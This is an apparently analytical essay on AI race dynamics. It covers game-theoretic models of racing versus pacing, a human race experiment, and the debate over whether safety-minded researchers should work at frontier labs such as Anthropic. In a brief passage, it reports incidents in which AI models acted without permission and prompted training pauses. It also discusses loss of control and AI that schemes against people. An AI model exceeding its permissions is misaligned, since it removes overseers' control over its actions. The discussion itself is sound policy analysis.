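In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that more firms mean more speed and less safety, but they are more hopeful that one firm's caution can influence its rivals. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and if one can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too (UChicago Harris (2026) explains the argument in plain language). A publicly funded project that put safety first could have a similar effect. The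 commitment has to be credible because rivals won't slow down for a company that might soon speed up again.

The same model explains why someone who dreads AGI might still hurry to build it. With enough firms in the market, each keeps racing even when it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that such a firm would also sincerely welcome rules that bind everyone.

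### When both companies can slow down safely

Companies can also watch each other and adjust their speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and it is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. "Pacing" in this model means advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

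A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Safety advances at a fraction g of top speed. The result depends on how λ, roughly the rate at which an all-out race would bring disaster, compares with two thresholds.

| Danger of an all-out race | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between the thresholds | Either racing or pacing |
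| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, while racing whatever happens no longer makes sense |

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, both racing and pacing are stable. Two level firms that pace together each get 0.400, and two that race each get 0.345. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340. It would lose very little by slowing down, but it has no reason to do so unless it expects the rival to respond.

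This situation is the most favourable for a race to the top, because companies could move from racing to pacing if their expectations of each other changed, without any change in the law. In the same situation, Anthropic could be right that a pause by one company would fail, and Amodei could also be right that a joint pause is possible.

When firms move to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits at the safety threshold while the follower catches up, and then they advance together, so the leader gives up its lead. Amodei, however, wants to pace the frontier without sacrificing commercial advantage, which is a different arrangement and probably harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the leader won't wait at all if safety has already fallen too far behind, which is a reason to start pacing early.

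Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger. If a firm's internal models stay hidden for some time, it can race ahead unnoticed and have a lasting advantage by the time its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, who would shorten the delay before racing is detected.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing because they can respond to what they learn only by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can instead use what they learn to punish a rival that breaks the pace. An evaluator who reported only whether a lab had kept to an agreed pace could provide most of the benefit of that information without revealing how close the labs are.

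### What a race to the top would need

Three OpenAI researchers asked when companies can avoid a race to the bottom. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five conditions that make it likelier that companies will all be careful:

- Each trusts the others to be careful (high trust).
- All of them gain a lot if everyone is careful (shared upside).
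- A careful company loses little if the others turn out to be careless (low exposure).
- A careless company gains little when the others are careful (low advantage).
- All of them lose a lot if everyone is careless (shared downside).

An invented example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a company earns 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 12 if only the rival is careful, 2 if only the company is careful, and 4 if neither is. The company then earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to be careful doesn't give it a reason to be careful too. If customers or courts punish carelessness enough to reduce the 12 to 9, the company can expect to earn more by being careful when it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If being the only careful company also earns 3 instead of 2, that threshold falls to one half.

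Anthropic's hoped-for race to the top would work mainly through these changes in exposure and advantage. A careful company that makes money shows others that care isn't ruinous. If it also attracts their customers and staff, careless companies gain less by cutting corners. But customers can choose the safer company only if they can tell which models are safe, and Askell and colleagues doubted that they could. The researchers noted that drug companies also want to reach the market quickly but don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure together make drug companies pay for their failures.

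They also admitted that being first may matter less in AI than people assume, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, companies have less reason to race, and there is less need for one of them to lead the others to higher safety standards.

None of these models includes a developer that changes what its rivals consider acceptable. Firms in them respond to a careful competitor only because their chances, risks or profits change. But a small addition to the *Precipice* model shows what such a developer would have to achieve. Let k be the amount of speed that a unit of safety costs, so that a team's score is c − ks. The runner-up must then reduce its safety by d/k to overtake, and the leader's safety becomes

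s = d/(ke)

The original model sets the cost of safety, k, at 1. In the earlier example, the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and safety is 0.4. If a careful company with the same enmity enters 0.1 behind the leader, safety falls to 0.2. If its research and commercial example also halve the cost of safety for everyone, to k = 0.5, safety returns to 0.4. Because the careful company halves the leader's margin, it has to halve either the cost of safety or the enmity between companies to undo the harm of joining.

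The real values of d, k and e are unknown, and the formula leaves out any political action a company might take. Still, it suggests that copied safeguards must reduce the burden of safety by a larger factor than the careful company's competition narrows the leader's margin, which is a better test than whether rivals have copied some safeguards.

In Gan's model, labs go faster when they feel safer, which is another reason for caution. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive at every lab and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But racing labs would raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent. The risk would then fall only to 66 per cent, so they would lose about a quarter of the gain.

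If every lab instead raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would cut it to 4 per cent. In this model, a race to the top in safeguards would be well worth having, but most of the danger would remain unless companies also agreed on speed.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and outside audits but did not promise to limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord could lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

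If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This offers some defence of openness, including the founders' decision to publish the scaling laws, but only if all the labs publish everything immediately.

### How people behave in a simplified race

Real players may not behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with pairs of people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more.

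| Own choice | Earnings if the rival plays safe | Earnings if the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of a setback.

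The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the races with a maximum risk of 10 per cent later.

The higher maximum risk may have made so little difference partly because a single unsafe choice was very profitable at both levels. In a nine-round race between two players who always play safe, each gets 59 (9 from the rounds and half of the prize). If one of them plays unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that player has a 6.7 per cent chance of losing all of it, so the expected payoff is about 103. With a maximum of 90 per cent, it is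 still about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data, using 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had. Among participants who had just played safe and were level with their rival, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

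The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each person's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, being ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely, if anything.

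The more useful finding for the race to the top is how players responded to their rival's last move. If people match safe moves as well as unsafe ones, a careful player may be able to keep a rival careful. But the researchers found this pattern only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't show that one player's move caused the other's. A new experiment could test for causation by pairing people with a programmed player that always chooses safe.

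Participants had small payments at stake and couldn't hire safety researchers, lobby a government or keep their progress secret. More than half of them came from South Africa or Poland, and there is no reason to think they resemble the heads of frontier labs. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it. An AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and bystanders, so a selfish developer would have even less reason to avoid it than these players had. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one.

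*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models playing the same game followed more extreme policies than people did, which makes them a poor substitute for human participants.

Role-playing games are much less controlled but allow players to do more of what real leaders do. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers began developing in 2018, players represent governments such as China and the United States or companies such as Google and Microsoft. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of the people who ran the games. They concluded that races are destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on international cooperation.

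These are the impressions of organisers who already worried about AI races. The game also puts players in a race from the start, so it can't show how likely a race is. But players can bargain and make promises, so organisers could give one company a strict safety policy in some games and compare how the other companies behave with and without it.

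## Whether caring about safety justifies building frontier AI

In most race models, an extra developer makes the race more dangerous, but several people who fear AI have founded, funded or joined a frontier lab anyway. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his decision to join one in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in late 2025. After about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, he was moving to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought its medical and economic benefits did not currently justify such a risk. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it instead.

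Amodei gives the benefits more weight. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that his father had died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That is a reason for somebody to build AI at some point. It doesn't show that people who think AI might kill everyone should build it now. Their case for taking part needs further premises:

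1. Others will build powerful AI whatever a careful developer does. Amodei wrote in 2024 that its development "seems inevitable".
2. The danger depends on who builds it and how. Amodei argued this in his November 2026 essay.
3. Safety researchers need the most capable models, as Anthropic argued in *Core Views*.
4. A careful company that succeeds commercially can change its rivals' norms and the law. This is Amodei's race to the top.
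5. A company can later spend its lead on caution. Amodei held this hope at OpenAI, according to Hao, and Anthropic's current policy promises a version of it.

The last three describe different ways a careful company can do good, so the case can still hold if one or two of them are wrong. But if Carlsmith is right about the benefits, the case depends on the first.

### "Someone else would build it"

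Every company can justify building frontier AI by arguing that its rivals would use it less responsibly. In October 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, called on safety-minded staff to leave the labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) complained that each American company believes it must build the technology first because only it would use it morally.

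The history of the labs supports him. Musk helped to found OpenAI partly because he distrusted Google with AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that he and his colleagues then left OpenAI because they felt its leaders did not take seriously the promise to build AI in the right way. Musk later started xAI. Each time, founders who distrusted the existing labs added another competitor to the field. Only one company can be the most careful, so if each competes because it thinks it is the most careful, all but one are wrong.

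The argument can still hold for one lab even if many people misuse it, and the labs do differ. Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have felt joining some of its rivals, though he acknowledged that people also give bad versions of the argument because they want "to be part of the action". But a founder who wrongly believes their company is the careful one will feel as sure as a founder who is right, so outsiders should give little weight to this confidence and look at what each company has given up for safety.

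A different objection treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone refused to build. On this view, a careful developer should follow the rule that it wants all developers to follow. The idea has a philosophical basis in functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons in the same way. Tallinn accepted that this was a fair criticism of his investments in AI. Carlsmith answers that some developers intend to build whatever anyone else does, so a careful company's choice doesn't determine theirs. Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic but did not rely on the theory, because he suspects that two people's reasoning is rarely similar enough for it to apply.

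Carlsmith's answer works for a developer who would race regardless, but less well for the closely connected safety-minded researchers at the leading labs. If any group's choices are correlated, theirs probably are, and the field might have moved noticeably more slowly if they had all refused to build frontier AI.

When companies believe that others will build AI anyway, they also help make that true. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* points out that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but describe themselves as locked in a race to make them more powerful. One company can't end that race by ceasing to believe in it, but the four or five leading companies might be able to if they did so together, at least for a while.

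### Does it matter who builds it?

In November 2026, Amodei rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that safeguards and testing affect whether criminals can misuse a model, and that the risk of people losing control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they understand its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

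Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Developers' choices can change the risk without making it acceptable. If a careless lab would run a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe and a careful one 40 per cent, it would matter a great deal which of them built the system, but anyone with the power to stop both should do so.

Carlsmith believes that no developer, Anthropic included, has a plan that a prudent civilisation would accept. He says the best plan he knows is either to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. For the latter, researchers would use systems they barely understood, and whose work they increasingly could not check, to make rapid scientific progress in a field where they can't learn from fatal mistakes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company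 does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

Amodei also compares Anthropic with a worse alternative, writing that if careful people don't build AI, the result may simply be to place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This argument is stronger if builders can control a superintelligence, because a dictatorship that built one first might never fall. If nobody can control it, it matters little whether it was built in Beijing or San Francisco. Carlsmith worries about both outcomes, but he thinks he is substantially more worried about loss of control than most people at Anthropic.

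Bengio rejects the argument about China because he thinks neither the United States nor China is ready to build such AI safely. He recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to place atomic weapons under international control, but the plan collapsed within a year because neither it nor the Soviet Union would leave the race first. This history is a good reason to seek an agreement, but he does not explain what would restrain China if only American labs stopped.

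Even if Amodei is right about authoritarian states, his argument is a weak defence of Anthropic in particular. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could build frontier models. OpenAI and Google would probably have kept the United States ahead without Anthropic. The argument supports having at least one strong lab in a democracy, as well as export controls on chips, which people can campaign for without building a model.

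### Research at the frontier

Amodei's September essay called current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If that is right, safety researchers need access to these models, but someone else can own them. METR's staff, for example, studied Anthropic from the inside without training a frontier model of their own.

Joe Benton, a safety researcher, left Anthropic for METR in August 2026 to do this kind of work. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he doubts governments will find the will to limit capabilities while nobody outside the companies can see the most advanced systems. An AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

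Independent researchers still depend on a company for access, and the company decides how much they may see and publish. Bengio concedes that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. Carlsmith had written about alignment fairly abstractly for years and wanted to learn what his ideas would look like in practice by working with the people most likely to carry them out.

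This is a good reason for a safety researcher to join an existing lab, but not to found another one. Anthropic's founders already had access to the most capable language models in 2020, because they had built them at OpenAI. To justify leaving, they must also argue that OpenAI would have ignored or misused their research. Amodei believes something like this, though he told the Council on Foreign Relations he would not go into detail.

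### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices?

Amodei told the same audience that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, and that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. OpenAI published a similar policy after three months and Google DeepMind after eight, but Meta and xAI took about seventeen months, and xAI's policy was only a draft.

Labs adopted these policies partly through imitation and partly because outside organisations encouraged them. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped Anthropic develop its policy and was promoting the idea to other labs. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and listed responsible scaling among the topics. The week before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was working on such a policy. Google DeepMind published its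 framework a few days before the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to have frameworks ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month.

The timing is therefore at least as consistent with government pressure as with admiration for Anthropic. But Anthropic had published its policy more than a month before the British guidance came out, so officials had an example to draw on. A careful company can influence its rivals by showing regulators what is practical. This may last longer than influence through admiration, because California and the European Union now have laws requiring such documents.

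| Practice | Anthropic's date | What rivals did | Other pressure on them | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy | September 2023 | OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, Meta and xAI in February 2025 | Summits, then laws | The documents did, but the promises to pause weakened |
| Delaying a chatbot's release | 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | None | No, Anthropic released Claude in 2023 |
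| Extra safeguards against biological weapons | May 2025 | OpenAI added its own in July 2025 | Its own policy and test results | No company has announced a retreat |
| Research on models' internal workings | From 2021 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar work in 2024 | Academics were developing the same methods | Partly |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | September 2026 | OpenAI promised the same within a day | Alarm about the Hugging Face incident | Too early to tell |

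The biological safeguards are the most costly practice in the table that a rival has clearly matched. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as a high biological risk two months later. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's example, but its own models were becoming capable enough to trigger its rules, so it might have acted in July anyway.

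Amodei also points to interpretability. He says Anthropic funded it for four years although it had no commercial value, and published all the results for others to use. Both large rivals later used sparse autoencoders, a method Anthropic had helped to popularise, which breaks a model's internal activity into pieces that are easier to understand. Google DeepMind's team scaled back its work on them in March 2025 after disappointing results. Dropping a method that doesn't work is good research practice, so this is little evidence about DeepMind's commitment to safety. Chris Olah, whom Amodei calls the field's founder, was already publishing interpretability research at OpenAI before Anthropic existed.

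Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is a clearer test, because no government asked for it. Amodei says the delay lasted about six months and that Anthropic was unsure whether it wanted to start a race. OpenAI, which did start the race, also spent about six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It had begun that work before the public knew about Claude, so it was not copying Anthropic.

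Rivals may have copied Anthropic's exceptions as well as its promises. Anthropic published an exception for cases where competitors are careless in October 2024. Google DeepMind published a similar one in February 2025, and OpenAI did so that April. The order of publication is as much evidence that they copied the exceptions as that they copied the promises.

Anthropic's rivals certainly followed its products. Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal, in February 2025. OpenAI had a comparable tool two months later and Google had one after four months. Both companies took longer to follow Anthropic in producing a safety policy. Anthropic probably shaped what safety policies look like and may have brought OpenAI's forward by some months. There is much less evidence that its example has persuaded a rival to accept a large commercial loss for safety.

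### Can a company spend its lead?

Carlsmith argues that a leading lab is well placed to share evidence of danger, support the right regulations and pauses, and redirect its AI systems to alignment research at the right moment. Critics reply that the right moment never comes, because a company with a narrow lead fears losing it, and one with a wide lead has investors, customers and staff who expect it to keep growing.

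Carlsmith largely accepts this worry. He is wary of any argument for joining Anthropic that relies on the company doing good at a serious cost to its business. He thinks it may at some point be right for Anthropic to leave the race on its own and work on public advocacy or alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

A reader of Amodei's essay asked whether investors would replace him with someone who maximised profits. Another reader answered that investors alone could not fire him, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats as of November 2024. However, a large enough majority of voting shareholders could change the trust and then replace the board. Some critics also doubt that the trust is independent in practice, because they suspect that Anthropic's leaders strongly influence whom it appoints.

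Investors can also influence the company without firing anyone. Anthropic needs their money to buy chips, and a falling share price would make it harder to recruit and keep staff who are partly paid in shares. Bengio says shareholders and profit constrain the people who run the labs. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. If most of his colleagues have not done the same, a decision to stop would threaten their savings as well as their work.

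Labs have sometimes accepted delays, so the claim that they never give up any of their lead goes too far. Amodei says the delay to the first Claude had "real commercial consequences", and Anthropic postponed training in November 2026. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reports, Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. No lab has yet accepted a delay that it expected would make it fall behind the frontier.

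Speaking out is easier for AI companies than stopping, and they could do more of it. Soares complained that Wikipedia tries harder to persuade people to donate $2 than AI companies try to rally the world to stop the race. That criticism was fairer before September 2026, when Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Bengio, who spoke at the same meeting, said their speeches were very similar to his own.

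### What happens if the cautious people leave

A reader who disagreed with Ellen argued that telling worried people not to work on capabilities slows progress only a little and mainly leaves the work to people who care less about the danger. The reader thought critics overvalue small delays, and asked how much delay worried people would have to cause by leaving to make up for this.

Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 capability researchers are seriously worried about extinction, and all 30 leave. The lab replaces 25 of them, and one in ten of the recruits shares the worry. The lab now has 5 per cent fewer capability researchers, and the share who are worried has fallen from 30 per cent to less than 3 per cent.

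This would be a serious loss only if those 30 people influence the lab's decisions, and Anthropic's example gives some reason to doubt that they do. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that employees are more concerned the more senior they are. He said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. So a company can keep racing even when many of its employees, including some in charge, are frightened. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

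Cautious staff may have more influence in an emergency, when they could refuse to work or warn the public. The early Anthropic employee who disputed Ellen's history had written down what would make them quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy. Another reader wondered what could count as a violation, now that the company had rewritten the policy when following it looked likely to become too burdensome. A commitment to quit over violations offers little protection if the company can change the policy.

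Ellen also argues that safety-minded people make scaling respectable. Carlsmith worries that his joining Anthropic will signal more approval of the company than he feels, and that it already employs too much of the safety community's talent. He responded by publishing his disagreements with the company, which agreed that he needs its approval only for public writing about his work there. Publishing these disagreements helps people who read his essay, but far more people will notice that he took the job.

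### Carlsmith, Coxon, Bengio and Tallinn

Tallinn faced the choice first, as an investor. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, because he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, although he saw that another lab meant "proliferation". He did not take a board seat himself but argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted.

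By April 2023 Tallinn believed this plan had failed. Anthropic had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, which came from an institute he had co-founded. Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions, though it endorsed its employees' letter on pacing three years later. Tallinn still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious lab, but he was not sure anyone should be doing such work, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

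His later reply to Ellen sounds less regretful. He did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest, since Anthropic's founders would have found the money elsewhere. He also spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety. If AI advances quickly, his shares rise and he can give more when he thinks safety work needs it most. This is a sensible hedge if his investments don't speed up AI. But if other investors would readily have replaced his money, it could buy only limited influence, and Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter suggests that it didn't buy much.

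Jacob Coxon made the opposite choice from Carlsmith and left the industry in early September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he went in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). His career is a small piece of evidence for Ellen's point about respectability, because Anthropic's reputation for caution attracted him to a job that made its models more capable.

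Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reproduced Coxon's resignation statement. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble". He thought that rushing to solve alignment during a race would require extraordinary confidence that no better course existed, and he believed one did. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more practical, but he feared that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

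Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, which he put at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Both he and Carlsmith can accept most of what Coxon says about AI. Carlsmith also thinks that a wiser world would not allow any current company to build superintelligence, but he doesn't think this settles whether a safety researcher should work at one, since a person can do good inside an institution that does harm overall. Coxon and Carlsmith may both have chosen correctly, because Coxon's job was to make models stronger and Carlsmith's is to help decide how a model should behave.

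Some of Carlsmith's readers were not persuaded. One wrote that the essay read like a full justification for refusing the job, and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. Another thought that he and Carlsmith simply gave the same objections different weight.

Bengio's appeal applies to people in Carlsmith's position as well as Coxon's. He doesn't judge those who stay, but he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He also distrusts the reasons people give themselves, because for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved. His warning about motivated reasoning covers anyone whose salary, shares or status depends on staying.

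It applies to Bengio too, since he was recruiting. He runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that will not scheme against people. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he hopes to raise billions. His plan therefore relies on careful people building advanced AI, in an organisation without shareholders. OpenAI also began as a non-profit but later needed investors to pay for larger models. LawZero may avoid this if governments keep funding it or its methods need less computing power.

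### The facts on which the disagreement turns

A simplified calculation shows which facts matter. A careful company's participation lowers the risk of catastrophe if

q × g > t × v

where:

- q is the chance that this company builds the first dangerous system, when a rival would otherwise have done so
- g is how many percentage points lower the risk is when the careful company builds it
- t is how many months earlier the system arrives because the company took part
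- v is how many percentage points of risk each extra month would have removed

With invented figures of q = 0.3, g = 10, t = 3 and v = 0.5, taking part removes 3 points of risk and adds 1.5, so it is worthwhile. If the company is only 3 points safer than its rivals, taking part removes only 0.9 points while still adding 1.5, so it does more harm than good. The calculation leaves out the company's influence on other companies, which would strengthen the case for taking part if they copy its safeguards and weaken it if they neglect safety to keep up.

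**Replaceability** affects both t and g. The case for taking part requires that, without the company, other developers would move almost as fast, so that t is small, but with much less care, so that g is large. Both can be true, but each needs its own evidence. If equally careful people would have run OpenAI or Google DeepMind in Anthropic's absence, g is small too. Carlsmith feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, but he admits that he must also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

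**The value of extra time** determines how much a careful company can speed up AI progress before it does more harm than good. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If 18 extra months would cut a 20 per cent risk to 10 per cent, each month is worth a little under 0.6 percentage points on average. Benton thinks that holding progress at today's pace could be a win, while Ellen's critic thinks small delays are worth little. They could all be right about different periods, because a month near the arrival of dangerous systems may be worth much more than a month in 2020. Anyone who values AI's benefits as Amodei does must also count the people who would die during a delay from diseases AI could have cured.

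**Whether the company will stop when stopping would hurt it** largely determines g. A careful company that carries on whenever a rival is close will take nearly the same risks as that rival, however good its intentions and research. Coxon left believing Anthropic was locked into the race. Carlsmith joined without being confident it would leave the race when it should, so the two disagree less on this question than their choices suggest.
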